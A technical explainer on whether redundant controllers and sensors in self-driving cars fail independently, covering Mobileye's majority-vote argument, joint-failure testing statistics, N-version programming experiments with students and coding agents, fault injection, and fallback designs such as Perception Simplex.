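Car makers have a strong incentive to assume independence, because it reduces the amount of testing. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who work at the driving-system maker Mobileye, aim for at most one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Checking this rate directly takes more than a billion hours of driving, because a car that averages one failure per billion hours could easily drive that long without failing. They compare this to recording the driving of 3.3 million cars for a year.

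Their solution is to build three sensing subsystems on different technologies and let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. There are two kinds of mistake. A miss is a danger that the system treats as safe, and a ghost is a safe situation that it treats as dangerous. The subsystems do not have to be fully independent. For each kind of mistake and each pair of subsystems, the paper assumes only that

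P(both make the mistake) ≤ c × P(first makes it) × P(second makes it)

for some constant c. The condition is one-sided because it sets only an upper limit, so subsystems that fail together less often than independent ones also satisfy it.

If each subsystem makes each kind of mistake with probability at most p, any two subsystems both make it with probability at most cp². The majority is wrong only if at least two subsystems are. There are three pairs and two kinds of mistake, so the probability of a dangerous mistake is at most 6cp². With c = 1, a target of 10⁻⁹ requires p to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Each subsystem then needs roughly 100,000 hours of testing, instead of a billion for the whole system.

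The saving depends on c, and shared conditions can make c large. Suppose two subsystems fail only in fog, which covers a share w of driving hours, and that in fog they fail independently with probability f. Each fails with probability wf overall and both fail with probability wf². Dividing wf² by (wf)² gives c = 1/w, so a rarer condition means a larger c:

| Share of driving in fog | c | Order of test hours per subsystem |
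|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 | 77,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 770,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 7.7 million |

These are still far below a billion. A fixed beta factor gives a much less favourable result. If 5% of each subsystem's mistakes coincide with the same mistake by another given subsystem, however reliable the subsystems become, the limit is 6 × 0.05 × p, and each subsystem needs about 300 million hours. The two models differ in whether the rate of joint failures falls in proportion to p² or only to p. Testing each subsystem separately measures p but cannot show which model is right, because it gives no information about joint failures. With c = 1, the argument also requires that a given second subsystem share at most about 1 in 77,000 of the first one's mistakes, which is a far stronger claim than the phrase "approximately independent" may suggest.

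Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that radar copes well with bad weather but may react to irrelevant metal objects, whereas cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report ghosts (objects that aren't there), because its light reflects off particles in the air. The condition applies to misses and ghosts separately, so these would not count as the same mistake. They add that a lidar reporting many ghosts would make the car drive slowly, so a needless emergency stop would do little harm.

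These arguments are plausible, but they do not give a value for c. If lidar and camera both miss a pedestrian in even a small proportion of foggy hours, those hours could account for most of the total. The arguments also cover only sensing mistakes. On clear ice, all three subsystems could measure the gap correctly and still classify it as safe if they use the same overestimate of how hard the car can brake.

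In an article carried by MacSurfer, Koopman doubted that lidar and radar failures would be as independent as the argument assumes, and said someone would have to demonstrate that independence in practice. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Navigant Research, objected that combining the sensors can itself introduce errors. The formula 6cp² has no term for a fault in the voting component.

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two completely separate self-driving systems. On its safety methodology page, Mobileye still calculates the chance of missing a critical object by multiplying the chances that each subsystem misses it. One subsystem uses cameras, and the other uses lidar and radar. Mobileye also lists the lower testing target for each subsystem as an advantage.

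In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (November 2024), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua now argue that a long average time between failures is critical but not sufficient. They say a developer must also eliminate unreasonable risks and be open about where the boundary lies. This added requirement could rule out a car that meets its average target but regularly fails in fog. It does not answer Koopman's objection, because a developer who claims to meet the average target by multiplying still needs evidence for c.

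## Test whether the two fail on the same occasions

Testing the two controllers separately puts only loose limits on how often both fail together. If the example car's primary and fallback each fail on 0.11% of demands, both could fail together on anything from 0% to 0.11% of them. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the general limits. If two controls fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both fail is at most the smaller of the two and at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 (or 0, if that is negative). To narrow the range, a tester has to run both controllers on the same demands.

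### Count the joint failures

The test has four steps:

1. Draw demands at random from the conditions the car will meet.
2. Run each demand twice from the same starting state. In the first run the primary keeps control throughout. In the second, the tester forces the handover at 45 m, even if the primary would have coped.
3. Count the demands on which both controllers failed, and compare that count with the number independence predicts.
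4. Look for whatever the excess cases have in common.

A demand is again a whole encounter with an obstacle rather than a single control cycle. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) similarly counts instances of a hazard that perception and the driving policy both mishandle.

For the third step, suppose the primary fails on F₁ of T demands and the fallback on F₂. If the failures are independent, the fallback's failures are scattered at random, and a share F₁/T of them will land on demands where the primary also failed. The expected number of joint failures is therefore

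E = F₁F₂/T

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measure how far the observed number O lies from this with

z = (O − E)/√V, where V = F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂)/(T²(T − 1))

A z near 0 is what independence predicts, and a value above about 2 is hard to put down to chance. With the car's failure rates from the earlier example, 100,000 random demands would give roughly these counts:

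| Road | Demands | Primary fails | Fallback fails | Both fail | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 99,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Icy | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| All | 100,000 | 110 | 110 | 10 | 0.12 |

For all roads together, z is about 28. The normal approximation behind z is poor when the expected number is this small, so the tester should also calculate the exact probability. If the two controllers failed independently, the chance of even two joint failures would be below 1%.

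The tester can trace the excess by splitting the demands by road type, as the table does. Within each road type, the two controllers fail together about as often as they would if their failures were independent, so ice accounts for the whole excess. The ten collisions still count, even though they have an explanation. If an excess had remained among the icy demands, the tester would have had to split them further, for instance into clear ice and snow.

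### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known test of this kind used programs rather than controllers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority answer. This should make the system highly reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

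Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. A version failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had been through several million tests.

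Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. The difference had a z value of 100.5. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by testing only for an angle of zero at the chosen vertex, forgetting that the angle could also be 180 degrees. In one pair of programs with this fault, one failed 231 times and the other 37 times, and the first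 failed on all 37 of those occasions too. Students at different universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with other programs.

They don't blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment. They conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than an assumption of independent failures would suggest, not that it is useless. They say they don't know whether the result extends to other programs.

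### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used five agent systems with 23 underlying models and asked for a version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

| | Students | Coding agents |
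|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number predicted by independence | About 126 | 115 |
| z | 100.5 | 29.2 |

The ratio of 429 observed joint failures to 115 predicted understates how alike the versions were. One very poor version failed 10,469 times, and chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the predicted 115. Among the 13 Pascal versions, we would expect 2.7 joint failures if the versions failed independently, but Ron and colleagues counted 419. They also counted 419 each among the Python and Rust versions. Since there were only 429 in total, these must be almost entirely the same tests.

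Most of the failures came from two of the 15 conditions, both of which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains the points. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points lie almost on a straight line. In that case, the smallest circle around the outer two also contains the third. Two other conditions were ambiguous about how to measure an angle, but this mattered only in very close cases.

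Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the angle errors better than the circle error, since a request to fit points inside a circle seems clear enough. The circle error looks more like a hard step that many programmers get wrong in the same way, which is how the difficulty models explain correlated failures.

Majority voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very poor version, which contributed 218 of the 387. But voting couldn't remove the shared error, and nearly a third of the groups still failed, on an average of about 416 tests each and 419 at worst.

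The repeat used one specification and one attempt per combination of agent, model and language. A broader study by Nogueira and colleagues, from July 2026, covered 224 programming problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts. On edge cases, such as maximum-size inputs, 71.8% did. Some of this excess must come from tests of unequal difficulty, because the formula for E treats every test as equally hard. Nogueira and colleagues separated the edge cases for this reason, but difficulty could still vary within each group.

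The study also compared the improvement from majority voting with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of three achieved 43% of the expected improvement, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all three programs came from the same model, the figure was only 27%. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the language, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. Even the best pair of models got only 97% of results fully correct, while the better of the two got 98% on its own. The study left out the largest frontier models, and stronger models tended to have more distinct failures, so the failures of current systems might overlap less.

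Testers should be cautious about a low z because programs with the same underlying fault can fail on different inputs. The researchers read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying fault of relying on overall totals and ignoring how the input was arranged. One shared mistake could likewise make two controllers fail on different demands in a test, then fail together on a demand the test did not include.

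### What carries over to controllers

These experiments are good evidence that using separate authors, languages or even AI models isn't enough to make failures independent. The shared faults clustered in a few difficult steps and at the edges of the input range, so those are probably the places to look. Bansal and colleagues cite correlated design faults in learned components as a reason to prefer redundancy from different algorithms or sensors.

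The numbers from these experiments do not apply to a primary and fallback controller. All the programs in an experiment had the same job, whereas a fallback that only brakes has none of the primary's code for planning a route through traffic, so shared programming errors should be rarer. But the programs always received correct input and ran no physical machine, so the tests had no equivalent of mud on a sensor or ice on the road, which can make both controllers fail together. Two controllers also cannot benefit from voting as the programs did, because they cannot form a majority.

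### Inject the events from the table

Random demands are an inefficient way to study rare events. If 1% of demands are icy, and both of the car's controllers fail on 1% of those and almost never otherwise, a tester needs 30,000 random demands for a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure, but only 300 icy ones. Testers can therefore use injection, which means causing the events deliberately. The events-against-assumptions table already lists which ones to try.

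*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes each injected fault by its type, the condition that activates it, its duration, its severity and the hazard it should lead to. For the car, one entry might be "range reading 10 m too long, from a gap of 100 m until the car stops, expected to delay braking by both controllers." Tsai and Hariri gave every system they compared the same schedule of faults, so that differences in the results came from the systems.

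The injected faults were bad high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. A Simplex monitor that checked only for physical danger detected none of them, and the vehicle completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also checked for violations of the mission's rules detected 59% of the faults and raised the completion rate to 73%. The Simplex monitor had worked as designed, but its specification was missing a requirement, which the fault injection revealed.

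Each event needs testing at several levels of severity. Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, added five levels of noise to an aircraft's speed sensors. At the lowest level the controller met all four of its requirements. At the second it no longer settled on the commanded vertical speed, and at the third it also overshot. A test at one level would have missed this progression. For the car, tests at friction coefficients of 0.6, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.2 would show where each controller starts to fail.

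The result also depends on how many components receive the fault. When Bozzano and colleagues made one of three replicated sensors faulty, the vote hid the fault completely. They expect it to get through once two are faulty. A tester can make the same comparison with a primary and a fallback by corrupting the primary's data alone, then the fallback's alone, then both. This is possible with false readings but not with real ice, which can't be confined to one controller.

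### One channel or both

Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) ran this comparison for several self-driving car designs in *The Safety Shell*. They use "channel" to mean a system with its own picture of the surroundings and usually its own planner. In the monitor-actuator, the design closest to the example car, a main channel drives, a safety channel checks its plans, and the fallback is usually emergency braking. The Safety Shell has two or three channels that can each continue the journey. It checks every channel's plan against every channel's picture, and uses emergency braking only if no plan is safe.

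The simulated faults were a wrong prediction of another car's movement, a missed object, an object seen in the wrong place, and a dangerous plan. Each lasted for the whole run, at target speeds from 8 to 25 m/s. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision:

| Design | Pictures of the surroundings | Fault in one channel | Wrong prediction in two | Missed or misplaced object in two | Dangerous plan in two |
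|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel (for comparison) | 1 | 78–100% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Monitor-actuator | 2 | 0% | 72% | 100% | 0% |
| Fused picture | 2 | 0% | Not tested | 100% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 2 | 0% | 72% | 100% | 0% |
| Two safety channels, distance rules | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When only one channel had a fault, all five designs with a second channel avoided every collision. When both channels missed the same object, the two-channel designs did no better than a car with no monitor. Injecting faults into one channel at a time would not have revealed this weakness.

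The last column is different because a dangerous plan leaves the picture of the surroundings correct, so the monitor could still detect the obstacle and brake. In a further test, the two channels failed at the same moment but missed different objects, one a pedestrian in the lane and the other a car in the next lane. No redundant design had a collision, because each channel detected the object the other missed. Every two-channel design crashed in every run in which both channels missed the same object.

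The three-channel designs recorded zeros because their third channel never received the fault. Hanselaar and colleagues did not report a run with the same fault in all three channels, and nothing in the designs suggests that they would survive one. The researchers also say that no method exists for measuring how different two channels are, and that generalising from their scenarios to all driving would be a fallacy.

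A collision rate of 100% is also conditional on both channels having missed the object, so the designer still needs to know how often that happens. If both miss the same object on 1 demand in 10 million, this fault adds 10⁻⁷ per demand to the overall collision rate.

### How many demands are enough

Suppose the two controllers get through n random demands without a joint failure. If the true rate of joint failure is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs this probability to be at most 0.05, which gives

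n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Joint failure rate to rule out | Demands needed without a joint failure |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |
| 0.000001 | About 3 million |

The demands have to be independent draws from the conditions of use. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which tests how lidar detects objects, counts "units", each of which is a frame or a whole recording treated as one draw. A thousand frames of the same icy junction could be closer to one unit than to a thousand.

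Three million demands for each controller means six million simulated runs. At ten seconds a run, a thousand computers could finish them in about 17 hours, but no test track could provide that many. Testing each condition separately reduces the number. If 3,000 random icy demands produce no joint failure, the joint failure rate on ice is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. If 1% of all demands are icy, ice adds at most 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ to the overall rate. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁶ would take 30,000 icy demands with no joint failure.

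If 3% of demands turn out to be icy, the limit on ice's contribution triples. The icy demands tested must also be a random sample rather than hand-picked hard cases. Dry roads still need evidence, and testing them to a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁶ would take three million dry demands. The saving in testing is therefore large only if something else, such as a proof about the fallback, covers ordinary conditions. Adding the earlier bound for dry roads, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, to the icy bound of 10⁻⁵ gives about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ for both.

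These numbers apply only if the test produces no joint failures, and even one failure raises the number of demands required. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) provides a formula for tests in which some failures are likely. If the true rate is about half the limit p, the formula gives roughly 7.7/p demands, or 7.7 million for a limit of 10⁻⁶.

*Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) uses a bound that lets a developer test each controller separately, without matching demands or assuming independence. If both controllers fail together at a rate of p, each must fail at a rate of at least p. The tests of the two can therefore be added together, so 1.5 million failure-free demands on each controller support the same claim as three million on the pair. But the bound applies only if neither controller fails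 in its own tests, and a primary that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 would fail about 1,500 times. In a matched test, those failures would count against the pair only if the fallback failed on the same demands.

Observing no joint failures is weak evidence of independence unless the sample is large. If each controller fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the failures are independent, the joint rate is 10⁻⁸. A test of 100,000 demands with no joint failures rules out only joint rates above 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is 3,000 times the rate expected under independence.

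### When the simulator has the same error

Only a simulator can run millions of demands, and it too contains a model of the plant. Suppose the simulator never lets friction drop below 0.5, and both controllers pass three million demands, which is especially likely if they also trained in it. The calculation above then gives a joint failure rate below 10⁻⁶, but that bound applies only to roads without ice. More runs would tighten the bound without making it more relevant to real roads.

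Knight and Leveson faced a version of this problem with their gold program. If it had shared a fault with all 27 versions, every output would have agreed and nobody would have noticed the fault. Missing it would not have undermined their conclusion that failures are correlated, since detecting another shared fault could only have strengthened it. But for a developer trying to show that joint failures are rare, every fault the simulator doesn't reveal makes them look rarer than they are.

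One way around this is to judge the outcome with a different model from the one the controllers use. Bozzano and colleagues generated their test scenarios from a simplified, linear model of the aircraft, then ran them on the full non-linear one. The simplification could affect which scenarios they tried but not whether the aircraft passed them. The second model still needs evidence separate from the first model's, since two models fitted to the same dry-road data would both be wrong on ice.

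The tester can also vary the simulator's parameters beyond the limits in the assumption register. For the car, this means friction down to 0.1, brakes that take 0.3 s to respond, a full load and a downhill slope. This method covers wrong values for quantities the simulator includes, but not effects it leaves out. For example, a simulator that doesn't model wheel slip will not produce a false speed reading at any friction coefficient.

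The tester needs the real car to find physics that the simulator leaves out. A few dozen stops on a wet or icy track are far too few to measure a failure rate, but they can expose a large error in the simulator's model. If the simulator predicts a stop in 41 m and the car takes 102 m, one run is enough to show the error. The stops are most useful in the conditions where the injected events brought the two controllers closest to failing together.

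## Design a fallback that rests on different assumptions

Tests can show where two controllers fail together, but preventing those failures means changing what the fallback depends on. For each assumption that both controllers need, the designer has four choices, listed from strongest to weakest:

1. Remove the assumption from the fallback.
2. Weaken it, so that it stays true during the events that defeat the primary.
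3. Replace it with an assumption that fails for different reasons.
4. Keep it, and watch it with a separate instrument.

Removing an assumption comes first, because an assumption the fallback doesn't need can't void its guarantee. Weakening it comes second. The weaker assumption can still be false, but only in a more extreme event, and the designer knows how extreme. Replacing it comes third, because the designer needs evidence that no single event defeats both the old assumption and the new one. Monitoring it comes last, because monitoring doesn't make the assumption fail less often and helps only if the alarm comes while the fallback can still act. This order is a rule of thumb. For example, a replacement such as a second range sensor that works through mud may help more than a slight weakening such as a slightly lower friction limit.

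Each choice has a cost, shown here for the example car:

| Choice | Example | Performance | False alarms | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Stop for any solid object, without recognising it | The fallback can stop the car but not finish the journey | Stops for harmless objects | Lower |
| Weaken | Verify braking down to a friction coefficient of 0.2 | The car brakes much earlier or drives more slowly | More, if distant obstacles now trigger braking | Almost unchanged |
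| Replace | Give the fallback its own range sensor | Little change if the sensor is as accurate | The new sensor adds its own | Another sensor to mount, power and calibrate |
| Keep and watch | Test the road's grip while driving | Little change until an alarm | The monitor adds its own | A monitor with its own assumptions |

### Sizewell B: a backup without software

At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a hard-wired part of the protection system backs up a part with about 100,000 lines of code, so shutting down the reactor doesn't depend on the assumption that the software works. Littlewood and Rushby explain that the software-based part is so complex partly because it tests its own hardware and manages its own redundant components. The hard-wired part omits these functions and needs no software, so a software error can't disable it. Either part can shut down the reactor on its own.

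The simpler secondary system also protects against fewer faults. According to a minister's written answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the UK Parliament, the primary system was designed to protect against all faults and the secondary against "the less unlikely faults". The plant therefore relies on the primary system's software alone for the rarest faults.

This division can be sensible. Suppose frequent faults occur once a year, rare ones occur once in 1,000 years, and the software fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Without a backup, the software would fail on a frequent fault about once in 1,000 years, but on a rare one only about once in a million years. A backup for only the frequent faults therefore removes most of the risk and can stay simple.

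The arrangement also costs some electricity. Because either part can shut down the reactor, the plant suffers the false alarms of both.

A fallback without software still depends on assumptions about sensors. Littlewood and Rushby note that nuclear protection systems commonly use channels that measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. A wrong temperature reading then affects only one channel.

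Hard-wired backups remain common in new designs. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, sees strong potential for independence in the backup proposed for Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor. For another design, ONR concluded that a hardware-based secondary system provided adequate diversity. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the control and protection systems in the UK version of the EPR reactor run on the same computer platform and both act on the control rods. However, the design adds a safety system with no computers.

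### Fault-tolerant barrier functions: allow for any one sensor being wrong

A fallback that has to measure something needs sensors, but it doesn't have to assume that every sensor is right. It can make the weaker assumption that the faulty sensors match one pattern on a list. Clark, Li and Zhang developed a method for this in *Control Barrier Functions for Safe CPS Under Sensor Faults and Attacks*.

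A control barrier function B(x) is positive inside a safe set of states and zero on its edge. For the example car, B can be the gap minus the stopping distance. An action u is acceptable if

Ḃ(x, u) + B(x) ≥ 0

where Ḃ is the rate at which B changes. B may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so the plant never crosses the edge.

To handle sensor faults, the designer lists the possible fault patterns, each of which is a set of sensors that may be wrong together. For each pattern i, a separate estimator leaves out those sensors and produces its own state estimate x̂ᵢ. The action has to satisfy

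Ḃ(x̂ᵢ, u) + B(x̂ᵢ) − mᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

where mᵢ corrects for noise and estimation error. If Ωᵢ is the set of actions that pass under pattern i, the controller picks an action in Ω₁ ∩ Ω₂ ∩ … ∩ Ωₘ. Whichever listed pattern is real, one of the estimators has left out the bad sensors, and the action is safe according to that estimator.

Suppose the car has three range sensors and is travelling at 20 m/s with a true gap of 50 m. Two sensors read 50 m and a muddy one reads 60 m. Each estimator averages the two sensors it keeps. Braking at u changes B at a rate of −20 + 20u/4.905, so ignoring the corrections mᵢ, the condition becomes u ≥ 4.905(1 − B/20):

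| Sensor left out | Estimated gap | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First clean sensor | 55 m | 1.4 m/s² |
| Second clean sensor | 55 m | 1.4 m/s² |
| Muddy sensor | 50 m | 2.6 m/s² |

The car must brake at 2.6 m/s² or more, which is correct for the true gap. With a single estimator that averaged all three sensors, it could have braked at only 1.8 m/s². However, when a sensor reads too short, the car must brake harder than necessary. If the third sensor read 40 m instead of 60 m, for example, the car would have to brake at 3.9 m/s² instead of 2.6 m/s².

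Sometimes the estimates differ so much that no action satisfies all the conditions. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) resolves such conflicts with additional estimators, each of which leaves out the sensors of two patterns. If two estimates conflict, the controller drops whichever one is far from the estimate that leaves out both sets of sensors. If there is still no acceptable action, it drops the patterns whose estimates fit their own sensors worst. This takes m + m(m − 1)/2 estimators for m patterns, or 6 for three patterns and 55 for ten. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems under Sensor Faults* (2022) instead compares state estimates with scans from a separate instrument, a lidar, and discards those that conflict.

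Zhang and colleagues train a neural network to serve as B. In simulation, their robot avoided a pedestrian while an attacker falsified one of its two satellite positioning sensors. A robot with an ordinary learned barrier function hit the pedestrian.

The list of patterns should come from the table of events against assumptions. If mud can cover two of the car's range sensors at once, the list should include those two sensors as one pattern. With only single-sensor patterns on the list, two muddy sensors reading 60 m would let the car brake at 1.4 m/s², which is too little. Adding the pair means the car would need a fourth sensor, because the method requires enough sensors to track the state after those in any two patterns are removed, and removing the muddy pair and the third sensor would leave none.

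All the estimators also use the same model of the plant. On ice, they all overestimate what the brakes can do, whichever sensor each one leaves out. *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems under Faults and Attacks* (Zhang, Li and Clark) extends the method to actuator failures, but the designer still has to list which failures to expect.

### Perception Simplex: replace learning with geometry

A car's fallback needs to detect obstacles, but it can do so without relying on training data. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) backs up a learned driving system with a lidar detector based on geometry. The detector finds where something solid blocks the road but doesn't identify it, since the car must avoid it whatever it is. If the learned system has missed an obstacle that the car could hit, the fallback applies the brakes.

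The lidar sends out a stack of beams at different downward angles. A beam that leaves the sensor at height H and angle ξ below horizontal is at height H − D tan ξ after travelling a horizontal distance D. On a flat road, neighbouring beams land at the same height, so the line between the points where they land has no slope. An obstacle makes the slope jump, and the algorithm marks a point as an obstacle if the jump exceeds a threshold (10° in the paper).

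For an upright obstacle on level ground, with no noise in the distances, Bansal and colleagues prove that the algorithm detects it if and only if one of these is true:

- At least two beams in the same vertical column hit the obstacle.
- One beam hits it, and the line to that point from the last ground point rises by more than the threshold angle.

For example, if a lidar is 2.184 m above the road and its beams are half a degree apart, then at 40 m the beam pointing down by 3° is 0.09 m above the road and the 2.5° beam is 0.44 m above it. An obstacle at least 0.44 m tall reflects both beams, so the algorithm detects it. A shorter one reflects only the lower beam. The line from the last ground point, 4.3 m closer to the lidar, to the point where that beam hits the obstacle rises by only about 1°, so the algorithm misses the obstacle.

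Because the beams are discrete, the minimum detectable height changes in steps with distance. Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line above the steps to get a simpler condition. Detection is certain if

h ≥ kD + c

where h is the obstacle's height, and k and c depend on the lidar and how it is mounted.

The safe speed follows from this. Given the shortest obstacle the car must avoid, the condition gives the distance at which detection is certain. Subtracting a safety margin leaves a distance S in which the car has to stop. During a delay L it covers vL, and braking at a takes another v²/(2a). Setting the sum equal to S and solving for v gives

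v = √((aL)² + 2aS) − aL

The paper gives a speed limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) for an obstacle 0.75 m tall, assuming braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s. The stopping distance at that speed is about 21 m, well within the simulated lidar's 100 m range, so the limit comes from the spacing of the beams rather than their range. The assumed delay is optimistic, because the safety layer's worst measured computing times add up to about 0.048 s, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s.

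Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision, an automatic check counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and found no real misses. In 153 cases the label in the data set was too large or misplaced, and in ten the detector had split one vehicle into two objects. In simulations below the speed limit, the car avoided a collision whenever braking from the start would have avoided it.

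The ride is slower, with some extra braking. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and the safety layer can stop the car but not steer it around an obstacle.

The new assumption is that the lidar's beams return. Unusual objects, which can defeat a learned detector, usually don't prevent that, but weather can. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. A range of 10 m lowers the safe speed to about 12 m/s. At a range of 1 m, the guarantee doesn't hold at any speed, because the sensor is 2.3 m above the road and its beams would not reach the ground.

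Both controllers still assume the same braking ability. On ice that allows a deceleration of only 1.96 m/s², the safe speed is about 9 m/s rather than 17.71 m/s, and the lidar can't measure how much braking the ice allows.

### Synergistic Simplex: using learned outputs again

Perception Simplex loses performance by braking for obstacles it could ignore, such as a parked car in the next lane. In *Synergistic Simplex* (May 2026), Bansal and colleagues try to recover some of that performance by letting the two layers exchange information.

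The safety layer can send the learned planner information about obstacles the planner missed and let it plan again before the fallback takes over. The safety layer still checks the new plan, so the fallback doesn't rely on any new assumptions. In a simulation with a planner that could use this information, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane.

It is riskier for the safety layer to rely on the learned system's output. Here, the safety layer uses the learned system's lane boundaries to locate an obstacle. It brakes if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, releases the throttle if it is in the next lane, and otherwise ignores it. Bansal and colleagues tested this in ten simulated runs per design, with an obstacle close to the car's lane. The car completed one of ten runs with Perception Simplex and seven of ten with lane information, without collisions. With an obstacle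 in the car's own lane, neither design had a collision in ten runs, but ten runs rule out only collision rates above about 26% with 95% confidence.

By the paper's theorem, the safety layer can use the learned lane detector's output and keep the original guarantee if the lane detector is independent of the learned obstacle detector. Two functions are independent if no chain of data flow leads from either to the other. The probability of an unsafe result then remains zero whenever the lanes are correct and only the obstacle detector is wrong.

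The price appears when both learned functions are wrong. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error leads directly to an unsafe action, f₂ the same probability for an obstacle error that nothing corrects, and f₃ the probability that a lane error corrupts the safety layer. The example values are invented:

| Design | Probability of an unsafe action when both are wrong | With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9, f₃ = 0.5 |
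|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.92 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.56 |

Bansal and colleagues regard this added risk as small and outside the guarantee. Its size depends on how often both functions are wrong together. Their definition of independence doesn't limit how often this happens, because it ignores common ancestors such as shared sensors. In the experiment, one neural network produced both outputs.

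Suppose each function is wrong on 1 demand in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 demand in a million, and using the lane data would add 0.36 unsafe actions per million demands. If glare in a shared camera caused half of each function's errors, both would be wrong on about 1 demand in 2,000, and using the lane data would add about 180 unsafe actions per million demands.

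Bansal and colleagues argue that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. But if the lanes are wrong, a car under Perception Simplex might drift yet would still brake for an obstacle it was about to hit, while a car under Synergistic Simplex might place that obstacle in the next lane and only release the throttle. The experiments assumed correct lanes and working sensors, so they couldn't reveal this problem.

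A stricter rule would let the safety layer relax its response only on information that shares no upstream source with the function it protects against. Lane boundaries from a stored map and satellite positioning might qualify, provided the learned obstacle detector used neither. The theorem remains true, but a designer who relies on it also needs to measure how often the two functions are wrong at the same time.

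### The example car, redesigned

The example car can combine several of these choices by adding a separate range sensor, a speed cap and a friction estimate from wheel slip.

The fallback gets its own radar, mounted away from the primary's non-radar range sensor. A different team calibrates the radar, using different equipment. The switch monitor uses the shorter of the two range readings, so mud that makes the primary's sensor read 10 m too long no longer delays braking. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) also recommends separate, highly reliable sensors for the backup channel.

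The speed cap weakens the friction assumption. The fallback still engages at 45 m, less 0.5 m for sensor error, and the monitor and brakes can take 0.18 s to respond. Perception Simplex's speed formula then gives these caps:

| Lowest friction coefficient covered | Speed cap |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.0 m/s (72 km/h) |
| 0.3 | 15.7 m/s (56 km/h) |
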